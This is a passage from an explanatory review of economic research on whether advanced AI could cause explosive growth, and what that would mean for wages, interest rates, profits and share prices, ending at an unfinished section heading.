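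At the historical pace, with machines automating 1.7 per cent of the remaining tasks each year, output per worker grows by about 2.5 per cent a year. At the computer industry's pace of 4.2 per cent, it grows by about 6 per cent. Growth of 30 per cent a year would require machines to automate roughly 17 per cent of the remaining tasks every year, ten times the historical pace. A constant pace, however high, produces steady exponential growth, so growth can explode only if the pace keeps rising.

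Automation inside AI companies may already be moving that fast. In the five months to August 2026, AI took over about a quarter of the remaining research and development work at Anthropic, under high-level human supervision.

Most critics of Jones and Tonetti accept the model's logic but dispute the speed it predicts. Responding to an earlier draft in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) objects that nothing in the model is specific to AI. All ideas go into a single stock, which raises productivity across every task according to a fixed pattern. The model has no separate loop in which AI ideas improve AI, and its inventors cannot target bottlenecks, where an invention would earn the most.

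This last omission seems the most serious. In the model, a hard task stays hard until general progress reaches it, but if human care or construction work becomes the scarce input in a rich economy, companies will spend enormous sums trying to automate it. Even so, a large reward does not guarantee that a problem can be solved. Jones's example is self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than twenty years after driverless vehicles competed in a 2005 desert race organised by DARPA, the US military's research agency.

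Coey also questions whether decades of past data can show how AI will affect research. AI might help scientists find and combine earlier work, or choose better experiments, which would change the returns to research that Jones and Tonetti take from historical data. Coey also suggests adding "digital workers", whose numbers could grow much faster than the human workforce. They would quickly relieve a shortage of programmers or analysts, but would make no direct difference to tasks that no digital worker can do.

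Coey's remaining objection is to Jones and Tonetti's assumption that either a machine or a person does a given task, which means a better computer does not make anyone better at a human task. If AI helps an electrician find a fault sooner, it speeds up the bottleneck without replacing anyone. Coey concedes that suggesting such changes to the model is much easier than building a model that includes them.

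Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, and attributes almost all of the difference from Jones's view to when robots will do general physical work as well as a typical person. Jones and Tonetti's examples of tasks that may need people for decades include looking after a confused dementia patient at night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. Bayesian Investor predicts that machines will outperform people at such tasks by about 2030, or at least at those that growth depends on. After that, energy and other constraints would limit growth instead of human labour.

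The evidence for this date is the rapid rise in the length of tasks that AI models can complete in METR's tests, and some progress in robot dexterity. METR's tests cover work on computers, and Bayesian Investor assumes that the trend extends to physical work. A stronger objection is that Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, depending on the industry, so they contain almost nothing about current AI.

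### An acceleration confined to AI research

AI research could also speed up without AI becoming much better at other work. Cunningham and colleagues model this by separating narrow capabilities from broad ones. Better algorithms raise both, but only narrow capabilities help find further improvements, and only broad ones raise economic output. Algorithmic progress can therefore accelerate while growth in broad capabilities and output does not.

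Whether broad capabilities also accelerate depends on how much each further improvement in algorithms adds to them. Suppose the loop's strength is 1.2, where anything above one means acceleration, and each 1 per cent improvement in algorithms reduces the benefit of the next 1 per cent for broad capabilities by 0.3 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues' condition for broad capabilities subtracts 0.3 from 1.2, giving 0.9. Because this is below one, broad progress slows down even as algorithms improve at an increasing rate.

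One reason AI may speed up some fields more than others is that some work is much easier to check. A computer can measure whether a program runs faster or verify a formal proof, so an AI system can practise these tasks millions of times without waiting for a person. By contrast, data on how well a hospital ward is managed are scarce and arrive slowly. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think that a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. They imagine AI solving old puzzles in mathematics and finding new materials by computational chemistry while messier fields progress slowly.

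Under the weak-link formula, such a lopsided advance has limited direct economic value. If AI became infinitely good at software and nothing else, GDP would rise by at most 2 per cent, unless σ is above one half. A narrow acceleration, whether it was brief or lasted for years, might not show up clearly in national output.

AI progress might also not stay narrow. AI systems searching for better algorithms could discover one that learns a new job from a few examples, or one that keeps learning while in use. Either would help with the work for which data are scarce. Cunningham and colleagues take this possibility seriously, but its probability seems hard to estimate in advance.

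So far, the measured effects of AI on output are small relative to its abilities. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. This result is equally consistent with narrow progress and with slow adoption, since even a capable system has no effect on a firm that has not yet reorganised its work around it.

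### Physical and social limits

Even an AI with broad abilities would have to work through factories, power grids, hospitals and governments, which would limit how quickly it could affect the economy. More intelligence could loosen each of these limits, though some much faster than others.

**Factories.** Existing plants could benefit within weeks or months, through improvements such as better scheduling or earlier detection of faults. New plants take longer, since someone has to build them and then install and test the equipment. Robots could speed up construction, but factories have to make the robots first. A stock of one million general-purpose robots that doubled every year would take ten years to reach a billion. Bayesian Investor believes that robot software can already learn about as well as people can, and that fairly ordinary hardware engineering is now the main obstacle. If so,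 AI could shorten the design stage considerably, and progress would then depend on how fast factories can multiply. This would delay the wider economic speedup by years, perhaps a decade or more, but wouldn't limit it permanently.

**Energy.** Conversable Economist points out that AI cannot create land or natural resources, so energy and physical goods would remain scarce. Sunlight is plentiful, but energy is limited by equipment such as solar panels, power stations, cables and transformers. AI can reduce the need for power almost immediately by finding algorithms that get the same result with less computing, but supply can grow only as fast as new equipment is built.

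Better algorithms may do less than they seem to when electricity for computers is short. Hans Gundlach and others, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, estimate that progress in algorithms cut the computing needed for the main stage of training by a factor of 2.5 a year for the largest AI models but only 1.5 for small ones. Some improvements evidently help only at a large scale. If AI companies could not get the electricity for larger computers, they would have to wait for part of the benefit of automated research.

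Money may also run short. Spending on computing that started at 1 per cent of GDP and tripled every year would exceed GDP in a little over four years. Long before then, its growth would have to slow to a rate closer to the economy's, unless AI had made the economy grow much faster.

A clinical trial that measures whether a drug keeps patients alive for five years takes at least five years, however well it is designed. AI can help more before the trial begins, by selecting better drugs to test. If only one candidate drug in ten succeeds, perfect selection would produce ten times as many successful drugs from the same number of trials, but each trial would take just as long. AI could also find early signs in blood or scans that predict the later outcome, but researchers would first have to follow patients for years to show that the signs are reliable.

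Some of the delay is a matter of choice. The first Covid-19 vaccines were authorised less than a year after the virus genome was published, because governments paid for steps to overlap and the disease was so common that trials produced answers in months. Overlapping the steps would also speed up a drug to prevent Alzheimer's disease, but its trials would not produce answers as quickly. GDP may be a poor measure of what is at stake. Conversable Economist suggests that better health could matter more for human well-being than any effect of AI on growth.

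**Law.** AI could draft a regulation or a permit application in minutes, but it cannot shorten a statutory consultation period or bring forward an election. People may also want time to think before they hand over decisions about medicine, credit or criminal justice. It can be technically possible to automate a job for years before it is legal. Cunningham and colleagues expect regulators, legal frameworks and democratic procedures to lag behind if AI accelerates. Because legislators can move quickly in an emergency, it is unusually hard to predict how long this limit will last, and it could be anywhere from a month to a generation.

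The law could also become stricter as AI improves. Jones argues that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring its dangers sooner. Large benefits require strengthening nearly every link in a chain, whereas someone using AI to attack the financial system needs to break only one. If the harms come first, governments will decide on restrictions before most voters have benefited much. Cunningham and colleagues now give political barriers more weight because the Trump administration moved away from its hands-off approach in response to Anthropic's Mythos model.

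**Local opposition** can block or delay data centres. It led to the cancellation of at least 20 projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026, according to figures from *The Economist* that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Over three years, developers cancelled projects worth $85 billion. These figures overstate the lost computing power if developers build elsewhere, and they leave out delayed projects. Better engineering could address some complaints within a design cycle or two by making data centres quieter or reducing their use of water and power. It would do little to satisfy residents who object to AI itself, and their number would probably grow if faster AI progress quickly put people out of work. Delays also weaken the economic feedback loop, because a data centre that opens a year late provides one less year of revenue to pay for the next one.

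## What would happen to wages?

The average wage is the labour share multiplied by output per worker. This is true by definition, because the labour share is total pay divided by total output. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, write it as

w = λ × Y/L

where w is the average wage, λ the labour share, Y output and L the amount of labour. Forecasting wages therefore means forecasting two numbers that advanced AI would probably push in opposite directions.

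Whether wages rise or fall can depend on a single percentage point of annual growth or of the labour share. Suppose output rises tenfold over 20 years with the same number of workers, while the labour share falls from 60 to 5 per cent. The average wage falls to 10 × 5/60, or 83 per cent of its old level. Output would have to rise twelvefold to leave wages unchanged, which takes growth of 13.2 per cent a year instead of 12.2 per cent. A tenfold rise would also leave wages unchanged if the labour share fell only to 6 per cent.

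The average wage covers only people who still have jobs. If half the jobs in the example disappeared, average pay in the rest would be 67 per cent higher than the old average, even though total pay had fallen by 17 per cent. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) shows that as an economy approaches full automation, total labour income can shrink because fewer jobs need a person, while average pay in the remaining jobs holds steady or rises.

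Wages can also rise for everyone while the labour share falls, since automation raises output too. Autor and Kausik show that, for a given amount of capital per worker, wages peak at a particular labour share. Automation raises wages until the share falls to that level and lowers them after that. Autor and Kausik estimate that twelve rich countries are all still above that level, and that in the United States a 1 per cent fall in the share (from 60 to 59.4 per cent, say) raises wages by 2.4 per cent.

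This estimate looks fragile. Its formula uses the logarithm of capital per hour of work. For a few hundred dollars of capital, that logarithm is positive if the unit is dollars but negative if it is thousands of dollars, so the choice of unit can reverse the answer. The estimate also assumes that the labour share falls because of technology rather than the market power of large firms. Finally, it describes small changes from today's share, and a fall to 5 per cent would be far outside the data.

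### A wage tied to computing power

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) argues that if computers could do all economically valuable work, including physical work through machines, the wage for an hour of human work would equal the value of what the computing power needed to replace it could produce. If replacing an accountant for an hour takes 30 units of computing power, and each unit adds $1 to output, the accountant earns $30 an hour.

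More computers raise output but not this wage. If the whole workforce is equivalent to 100 million units of computing power and computers supply another 100 million, labour earns half of all income. Once computers supply 9.9 billion units, labour's share falls to 1 per cent, although wages have not changed. Restrepo cites an estimate that computing capacity could eventually reach 10^54 operations a second, compared with at most about 10^28 for all human brains, so the labour share tends to zero.

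Some work may stay with people. Restrepo distinguishes "bottleneck" work, such as producing food and energy, without which growth would stall, from "supplementary" work, such as hospitality and crafts. Machines eventually take over all the bottleneck work, at least in part, but some supplementary work may never be worth the computing power. Pay in those jobs is still capped, because employers would automate them if workers cost more than the computing power needed to replace them.

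Better algorithms do not necessarily lower the wage. If they halve the computing power needed for every task, replacing the accountant takes 15 units instead of 30, but each unit produces twice as much, so the wage is still $30. The accountant's wage falls if AI improves faster at accounting than at other work.

Restrepo also proves that, in this model, total wages cannot end up lower than they were before AI. If 1 per cent of workers moved to a zone without AI and worked as they used to, they would produce as much as they did before. If wages outside fell below that level, someone could profit by setting up such a zone, and competition would push wages back up. Output therefore always grows by enough to make up for the falling labour share, and the 83 per cent example could not happen.

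The proof covers workers as a group, so workers in some occupations can still lose. It also assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. But a zone without AI would also need land and energy, and would have to outbid the AI economy for them.

### Crowding into physical work

In *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, a Brookings Institution working paper, Kording and Marinescu (2025) assume that AI can take over only part of the economy. They divide production into intelligence work, which can be done remotely, and physical work, which must be done in person. Surgery and classroom teaching count as physical. In their model, the two kinds of work are complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.6, so physical work limits how much extra intelligence can add to output.

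As AI takes over intelligence tasks, workers move into physical ones. This raises output, which pushes wages up, but it also crowds more people into the same workshops and hospitals, which pushes wages down. With the paper's main parameters, the result is

% change in wage = 1.67 × (% change in output − % change in the physical share of employment)

If a round of automation raises output by 3 per cent and the share of workers in physical jobs by 5 per cent (from 40 to 42 per cent of the workforce, for example), wages fall by about 3.3 per cent. In this version of the model, wages can fall only if the physical share of employment rises, so that share is worth watching.

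In the main simulation, wages rise at first and then fall as automation nears completion. Kording and Marinescu say they chose two of the parameters to illustrate this rise and fall. When they give physical work a weight of 0.35 instead of 0.20, wages rise throughout.

The simulation also keeps the amount of AI capital fixed, whereas fast self-improvement would increase it. In another simulation, AI takes over all intelligence work within five years, while AI capital doubles every six months and so grows about a thousandfold. Wages rise throughout before levelling off. They do not fall even if AI capital doubles only every two years. Wages do fall if AI capital grows that slowly and online products can easily replace physical ones, but they recover after full automation and can then grow without limit.

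In this model, a fast acceleration in software would be fairly good for average wages, as long as robots remained poor substitutes for people.

### When machines can do the physical work too

Trammell and Korinek compare the arrival of capable robots to immigration. If the newcomers have exactly the same skills as the residents, wages are unchanged once investment has provided equipment for everybody. If their skills differ even slightly, residents as a group gain from specialising. This assumes plentiful natural resources. If resources are scarce, robots and people compete for them, and wages can fall.

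The table gives the long-run results when technical progress improves only machines:

| Machines as substitutes for people | Natural resources | Long-run wage |
|---|---|---|
| Close but imperfect | Not scarce | Rises rapidly |
| Perfect | Not scarce | Stagnates |
| Close but imperfect | Scarce, earning 5% of income | Rises if the elasticity of substitution is below 20 |
| Perfect | Scarce | Falls towards zero |

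An elasticity of 20 is extremely high, so machines and people would have to be almost interchangeable for wages to fall at today's resource share. If technical progress also makes people more productive, wages are higher in every row.

Robots can lower wages even when land is plentiful, by drawing investment away from the equipment that people use. If a robot factory returns 20 per cent a year, nobody will invest in a human-driven digger that returns 10 per cent. In Trammell and Korinek's example, with a capital share of one third in the sector that employs people, a fourfold rise in robot productivity halves wages if people's productivity stays the same. To keep wages from falling, people's productivity has to grow at least half as fast as that of robots.

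Wages can also rise for a long time before they fall. In a 2024 simulation by Korinek and Donghyun Suh, they follow this pattern and end at a low level once machines can do everything. Trammell and Korinek now consider that final level arbitrary, because the same economic data fit a much higher one equally well. The early rise is more robust, because people concentrate on fewer tasks while machines do the rest. Rising average wages during partial automation are therefore weak evidence about what full automation would do to wages.

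### Could wages fall below subsistence?

Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, an essay from a research group that studies AI trends, gives a 1 in 3 chance that wages fall below the cost of staying alive within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. The argument goes as follows:

1. Companies can add AI workers as fast as they can add hardware, but railways and buildings take longer. Each additional worker, human or artificial, then has less equipment and produces less.
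2. Investment can eventually supply more buildings, but it cannot supply more land or unlimited energy.
3. Better technology can compensate for a long time, though not forever. Productivity growth of just 1 per cent a year for 30,000 years would multiply output per unit of input by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.
4. Before the Industrial Revolution, wages below subsistence reduced the population, which made labour scarcer and pushed wages back up. AI workers need only electricity, so they would keep working at wages on which people starve.

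The reasoning seems right for the very long run, but the argument about land is a weak basis for a forecast for this century. In Epoch AI's formula, if land earns 5 per cent of income and both capital and the total number of workers grow a millionfold, wages only halve, and a doubling of productivity would cancel that. For wages to fall by 98 per cent, capital and the number of workers would have to grow by a factor of about 10^34, or about half a million if land earned 30 per cent of income. The argument therefore depends on whether land comes to earn a much larger share of income, which could happen if nothing else can replace it. The forecast for the next 20 years seems to rest more on the first step, the shortage of buildings and equipment.

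Land could also become more expensive because households want more of it. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (Song, 2026) shows that automation raises the rent on goods in fixed supply only if people spend less in total on the automated goods. Suppose a household spends $500 on automated goods and $500 on rent. If the goods become 90 per cent cheaper and the household buys five times as many, it spends $250 on them and has an extra $250 to bid for housing. The same wage could then buy far more automated goods but a smaller home. If the household instead buys twelve times as many, it spends $600 on them and has less left for rent.

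People would not necessarily starve if wages fell below subsistence. Epoch AI points out that they could live on dividends, government payments or charity, so the outcome would depend heavily on who owned the machines.

### What comparative advantage guarantees

The standard reply is that people will always have a comparative advantage in something, even if AI is better at everything. Noah Smith's 2024 blog post *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* illustrates this with a medical appointment. In an hour, a certain amount of computing power could produce $1,000 of value doing a doctor's work or $2,000 doing electrical engineering, while a human doctor produces $200. It makes sense to use the computing power for engineering and leave the appointment to the human doctor, even though the AI is five times as good at it.

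The doctor could charge no more than it would cost to use AI instead. In an hour, the doctor does a fifth as much medical work as the AI, so replacing that hour would take a fifth of the AI's hourly computing power, which would be worth $400 in engineering. If computing power became so plentiful that the AI's full hour was worth only $500 in engineering, down from $2,000, the most the doctor could charge would fall to $100. That is half the value of what the doctor used to produce in an hour, even though the doctor would still have a comparative advantage in medicine.

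Comparative advantage guarantees that people and AI can produce more by specialising and trading than by working separately. It also guarantees that people need not be worse off than they would be without trade, but only if they keep the resources they would need to support themselves without it. For example, a farmer who owns a field can still live off it without trading with AI, but a tenant farmer can lose the field if a data centre offers the landlord more. Comparative advantage does not guarantee any particular wage or number of jobs, or that a job will last long enough to be worth training for.

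Smith accepts much of this. The optimistic case requires a limit on AI that does not apply to people. Smith suggests the supply of chips, since the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years. Energy is not such a limit because people need it too. Horses kept their comparative advantage in pulling things after the car arrived, but the land and human effort they needed had become more valuable in other uses, so the horse population collapsed. Smith therefore favours laws that stop data centres from taking too much land and energy.

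Smith also expects that people in a much richer society would happily pay $2,000 for a doctor's appointment. In Restrepo's model they would not, because AI could treat them equally well for the cost of the computing power. Smith's prediction is therefore right only if patients insist on a human doctor.

### Jobs that people want people to do

Some customers probably will insist on a human. Trammell and Korinek list childcare, sport, the arts, religious services and the oversight of AI systems as possible examples. Restrepo is more sceptical, asking whether anyone would still choose a human therapist over an AI that matched the best therapists in the world, was always available and never got tired. The usual cap on wages applies if enough computing power can make up for the missing human touch. But there is no cap if customers value the fact that a person is doing the work, as spectators at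 a football match do, because no amount of computing power can provide that.

Even a small sector of this kind could make a large difference to wages. If people always spent 5 per cent of their income on work that only humans could do, the labour share could never fall below 5 per cent. In the example at the start, wages would fall to 83 per cent of their old level, but would then double whenever output doubled.

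It is hard to know whether 5 per cent is realistic. Trammell and Korinek note that total spending on horses and sailboats has not approached zero since better machines replaced them, but conclude that economic theory cannot predict what old-fashioned human services will be worth. Even if spending on these services does not fall, it might support far fewer workers, as it did with horses. Much of the spending could also go to a few famous athletes and performers.

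### The transition

Average wages can rise while most people's wages fall. Suppose ten workers each earn $100 a day, and automation cuts the pay of nine of them to $70 while the tenth, whose skill has become the bottleneck, now earns $600. The average rises to $123, but the median falls to $70. So far, AI has had mixed effects on inequality. In studies that Trammell and Korinek cite, it narrowed productivity gaps between workers within coding, customer service and writing, but widened them in debating and among entrepreneurs in developing countries.

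Restrepo's model has two kinds of transition. If computing power is the limit, companies automate a task only once they have enough computing power to make it worthwhile, and total wages rise smoothly. If algorithms are the limit, there is already enough computing power, so companies automate a task as soon as AI can do it. Workers may then earn a large scarcity premium for the tasks AI still can't do, and lose it suddenly when AI can do the last of them.

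Fast self-improvement could produce either a gradual or an abrupt change. If it produced AI that could do every job but only at great expense, computing power would be the limit and the change would be gradual. But better algorithms usually also reduce the computing power a task needs, as they have for language models since GPT-2. That makes an abrupt change more likely, at least for office work.

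Jones and Tonetti estimate that automation has historically taken over 1.7 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year. At that pace, automating half of them would take about 40 years, roughly a working life. Many people could reach retirement before their occupation disappeared, and their children could train for something else. At 17 per cent a year, the pace required for 30 per cent growth in their model, it would take less than four years, about as long as a university degree. Growth that fast could make long-run wages high, but the automation behind it would outpace people's ability to change jobs.

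Retraining becomes a bad investment at that speed. A bookkeeper who loses a job paying $50,000 a year might have a choice between taking a $30,000 job immediately and studying full-time for two years to get back to $50,000. Even with free tuition, studying means giving up $60,000 in pay, which takes three years in the new occupation to earn back. If AI takes over that occupation after two years, the bookkeeper would have been better off taking the $30,000 job. Smith also worries that AI could take over medicine for a decade, causing medical schools to shrink, and that computing power could then become so valuable elsewhere that society would want human doctors again.

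New kinds of work have helped workers in the past. Nobody was a web developer or data scientist a century ago, and Trammell and Korinek warn that lists of existing tasks understate how much machines would have to learn. But new work protects people only if they can learn it before AI does. Once machines have all the abilities that underlie human work, they can do both new tasks and old ones.

The labour share could also fall before output has had time to rise, since software spreads faster than anyone can build factories. If the labour share halves within three years while output grows by only 20 per cent, wages will fall to 60 per cent of their old level. If output later reaches ten times its original level and the labour share stays the same, wages will be five times as high as at the start. But a worker who is 60 when the fall begins may have retired by then.

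Lower wages could delay the recovery. Edhan and Hellman point out that workers' savings finance part of the investment in automation, so automation that cuts wages too quickly can reduce the funding for further automation until machines generate enough income to pay for more machines.

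## What would happen to interest rates, profits and share prices?

In standard models, an expected growth explosion raises the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) because people save less and the demand for loans grows. People who expect to be rich in ten years have little reason to save now, and some want to borrow. Machines also become more productive, so companies want to borrow more to buy them. If a $100 machine earns $20 a year after wear and tear, a company gains by borrowing to buy one at any interest rate below 20 per cent.

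Long-term interest rates could react years before growth itself does. An investor who expects an acceleration in 2035 can sell a thirty-year bond today.

### The Ramsey rule

The effect of expected growth on saving has a simple formula, the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + θg

Here r is the real interest rate and g is the growth rate of consumption per person. ρ is impatience, the rate at which people discount the future just because it is later. θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. An extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much if θ is one, and a quarter as much if θ is two.

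*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) sets ρ at 1 per cent and θ at one. Growth of 2 per cent then gives a real interest rate of 3 per cent, and growth of 30 per cent gives a rate of 31 per cent. If θ is two, the rates are 5 and 61 per cent.

Companies borrow until another machine earns no more than the interest rate, and people adjust their saving until growth and the interest rate satisfy the rule. The higher productivity of machines therefore does not add a separate increase to the interest rate. If machines return 31 per cent and θ is one, people save enough for their consumption to grow by 30 per cent a year.

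Uncertainty about growth, by contrast, lowers interest rates, because people save more when they might end up poor. A fuller version of the rule subtracts θ²/2 times the variance of growth. If θ is two and the standard deviation of growth is 10 percentage points, this lowers the interest rate by 2 percentage points.

### Bonds and shares

A bond that pays $100 in ten years is worth $74 today if the interest rate is 3 per cent, but only $39 if it is 10 per cent. If the payment is 30 years away, the same rise in the interest rate cuts the bond's value from $41 to $6. Anyone holding long-term bonds when investors came to expect explosive growth would therefore lose a large part of their savings, even if the borrower paid in full.

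Share prices could go either way. Faster growth makes future profits larger, but higher interest rates reduce what each future dollar is worth today. Suppose a company earns $100 this year and its profit grows as fast as the economy. With ρ at 1 per cent, the Ramsey rule gives these values today for the profit it will earn in ten years:

| θ | Growth of 2% | Growth of 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $100 (interest rate 2%) | $313 (interest rate 16%) |
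| 1 | $91 (3%) | $93 (31%) |
| 2 | $75 (5%) | $12 (61%) |

Shares become more valuable if θ is below one, because the growth of profits outweighs the discounting. If θ is above one, the discounting outweighs that growth and shares lose value, even though the company earns far more than it would have otherwise. At one, the two effects roughly cancel.

Economists disagree about whether θ is above or below one. According to Chow and colleagues, macroeconomic papers often put it above one, while papers on asset prices typically put it below. They give the example of a study of mortgage borrowers that implies a θ of ten, so that news of faster growth would make shares collapse. (One sentence in their draft reverses the condition for falling share prices, but this example is right.) But with a θ of ten, the simple rule would also give a real interest rate of 21 per cent at 2 per cent growth, far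 above what people actually pay.

### Who would get the profits?

Total profits would probably grow enormously. In the wage example above, output rises tenfold in 20 years while the labour share falls from 60 to 5 per cent, so the income of capital owners rises almost 24-fold. Today's shareholders would receive only part of this, because somebody has to pay for the new factories and computers. If the economy needs 20 times as much capital, each dollar of capital earns only about 19 per cent more than before.

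Competition can pass most of the gains to customers. Suppose a company with sales of $100 and costs of $90 uses AI to halve its costs. Its profit rises from $10 to $55. If its rivals do the same and prices fall by half, its profit falls to $5. AI companies selling similar models would face the same problem. The profits would then go to the owners of whatever rivals could not copy, such as scarce land or an unmatched chip factory.

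Governments might also take a share of the profits. A 50 per cent tax would halve their value to shareholders. The risk of expropriation reduces the value of future profits in the same way as a higher interest rate. At an interest rate of 3 per cent, $100 of profit in ten years is worth $74 today, but only $45 if there is a 5 per cent chance each year that the state seizes the company. Chow and colleagues think it plausible that a government would try to nationalise a company that developed truly transformative AI. Some companies might give up profits voluntarily. When Chow and colleagues wrote in 2023, OpenAI had committed to capping its investors' profits.

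The company that gains most from AI may not be publicly traded, so a share index could include many companies that AI harms and leave out the one it helps most. A rise in one chipmaker's shares is also weak evidence of faster economic growth, since investors may expect that company to earn a larger part of an economy growing at its usual rate.

### What low interest rates imply

Interest rates avoid many of these problems, because a safe bond pays the same amount no matter who profits from AI. In a January 2023 essay, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish pointed out that real interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or financial markets were badly wrong about it. They define transformative AI as AI that raises world growth above 30 per cent a year or causes human extinction.

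Their argument depends on interest rates rising with growth, but earlier studies had found a weak or even negative link between the two. Those studies mostly estimated expected inflation from past inflation. Chow and colleagues instead used bonds whose payments rise with prices, and professional forecasts of growth and inflation for 89 countries. When forecasters raised their ten-year growth forecast by 1 percentage point, real interest rates rose by about half a point on average (estimates range from 0.2 to 1). In the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, higher real rates also tended to precede faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years.

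The direction of this link is fairly convincing, but the link is a weak basis for forecasting. Changes in expected growth explain only 1 to 10 per cent of the variation in changes in real rates. The data also come from ordinary economies, where growth forecasts rarely change by even half a point between surveys, while the theory has to cover a jump of 28 points.

By 2026 real rates were higher. In the Mercatus Center podcast *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded in March, Halperin put the 30-year real rate at 2.75 per cent, the highest in 20 to 25 years. He considered this within historical norms and far below what investors would demand if they shared the beliefs about AI held in San Francisco. He also said that one could hardly use interest rates to tell growth of 5 per cent from growth of 2 or 3 per cent.

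Long-term rates also reveal less about probabilities than they seem to. Suppose investors see a one in ten chance that, within 30 years, AI either kills everyone or makes people so rich that an extra dollar hardly matters to them. Either outcome would make a bond's payment almost worthless to them, so a 30-year bond would lose about a tenth of its value today. If its yield would otherwise be 3 per cent, that loss, spread over 30 years, adds less than 0.4 of a percentage point. Even a 50 per cent chance adds only about 2.4 points. For a ten-year bond, the same chances within ten years would add about 1.1 and 7.4 points. A real rate of 2.75 per cent is therefore good evidence that investors were not confident of transformative AI within ten years, but it does not show that they thought it very unlikely within 30.

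### Where the link could fail

**Fear of catastrophe** also raises interest rates, because people save less if they may not live to spend their savings. An extra 1 per cent annual risk of extinction adds about 1 percentage point to ρ. There is some evidence that individuals behave this way, as people in Malawi saved more after a new AIDS treatment raised their life expectancy. Low rates are therefore evidence against both utopia and extinction, but high rates could mean that people expect either. Fear of a catastrophe that people would survive has the opposite effect, because savings are most valuable to people who have lost everything else.

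**Unequal gains** could keep interest rates low even if growth accelerates. With the values of ρ and θ above, someone who expects to consume 2 per cent less every year would accept a real return of −1 per cent. If AI enriches people who own shares while most savers fear for their wages, the savers may bid up the price of safe bonds, which would lower their yield. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) reproduces the abstract of a paper by Caleb Maresca that models this. In his model, growth rises from 2 to 11 per cent, but the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero, and the extra return that investors require on shares rises from 6 to over 20 per cent.

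Inequality could also raise interest rates. Maresca's earlier paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), models households that compete to build up wealth before AI arrives, because their wealth will determine how much they gain from it. In the model, one-year interest rates rise to between 10 and 16 per cent, compared with about 3 per cent without this competition. Maresca's two models give opposite results because they make different but reasonable assumptions about who gains from AI and how.

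For growth to raise interest rates, it must also make extra consumption less valuable. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth is "not really one thing". If growth consists of new goods, such as a cure for ageing, people may save their money until they can buy them. People who care only about having more than their neighbours would also not save less if everyone became richer together.

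Investors may be wrong, or those who are right may be unable to move the price. An investor who expects interest rates to rise can borrow bonds, sell them and buy them back more cheaply if rates do rise. If rates go from 3 to 10 per cent, this earns $36 on a bond that pays $100 in ten years and was sold for $74. But if rates first fall to 2 per cent, the bond rises to $82, and a trader who has borrowed heavily may have to close the position at a loss before rates rise. Ordinary households can rarely borrow much against income they expect only after an AI boom. Investors can profit from a bet on human extinction only by selling the position beforehand to others who have become worried.

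### Bond yields around AI model releases

If investors take transformative AI seriously, news about AI should move interest rates. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) tested this by examining how US government bond yields changed when AI companies released new models. The paper's July 2026 version covers 30 release dates of major models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025.

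Bond yields fell, on average by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and the decline persisted for about six weeks after the models' release. The decline began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, perhaps because some outsiders already had access to the models. Yields on inflation-linked bonds also fell, so lower expected inflation cannot explain the whole decline.

To check whether chance could produce such a pattern, Andrews and Farboodi moved the releases to random trading days in the same year 5,000 times. After correcting for testing many bonds at once, random dates gave a result this strong about 4 per cent of the time for a window of 15 trading days either side of a release, and 13 per cent of the time for a 30-day window. A second test, which kept the release dates but shifted the bond data in time, gave 8 and 15 per cent for the same two windows.

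The expected date of general AI on the forecasting site Metaculus moved closer around 17 of the releases and further away around 13. Yields fell significantly only around the first group. Randomly chosen dates matched that fall less than 1 per cent of the time in the 15-day window and 4 per cent of the time in the 30-day window. Good news about AI progress apparently lowered interest rates, although under the Ramsey rule it should raise them.

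In a simple version of the theory with θ at two, each release lowered either expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or the annual probability of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, expected growth would have fallen by about 1.5 points, which is most of normal growth in income per person. That is hard to believe, and Andrews and Farboodi treat it as a reason to consider other explanations. One is that the gains are unequal, and another is that AI makes wealthy people richer and they save most of the extra money.

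*U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (Kung, Lustig and Paron, 2026) offers a third explanation, that faster growth would raise tax revenue and make government debt safer, so investors would accept a lower yield on it. If so, the cost of insuring against a US government default should have fallen around the releases, but Andrews and Farboodi found no clear pattern.

Neither the S&P 500 nor Nvidia's shares moved systematically around the releases, which makes the result more puzzling. If news about AI moves government bonds, one would expect it to move the shares of the company that makes most of the chips too.

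*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) confirms the finding but casts doubt on its meaning. Björkegren studied 24 closed models and 23 open ones, whose weights anyone could download. Yields fell by roughly 0.1 percentage points in the 15-day window around closed releases, as Andrews and Farboodi had found. They rose by about the same amount around open releases, although some tests could not distinguish this rise from the general trend. The net effect of all the releases was close to zero.

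Investors may think that open models spread the gains more widely or require more borrowing. But if yields were responding only to faster AI progress, open and closed models should have moved them in the same direction. Björkegren also found no meaningful difference between releases that brought the Metaculus date closer and those that pushed it back, which weakens the other study's most striking result. The event studies make it fairly plausible that AI news affects bond yields, but they do not establish which way yields would move if investors expected an explosion.

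### Interest rates in late 2026

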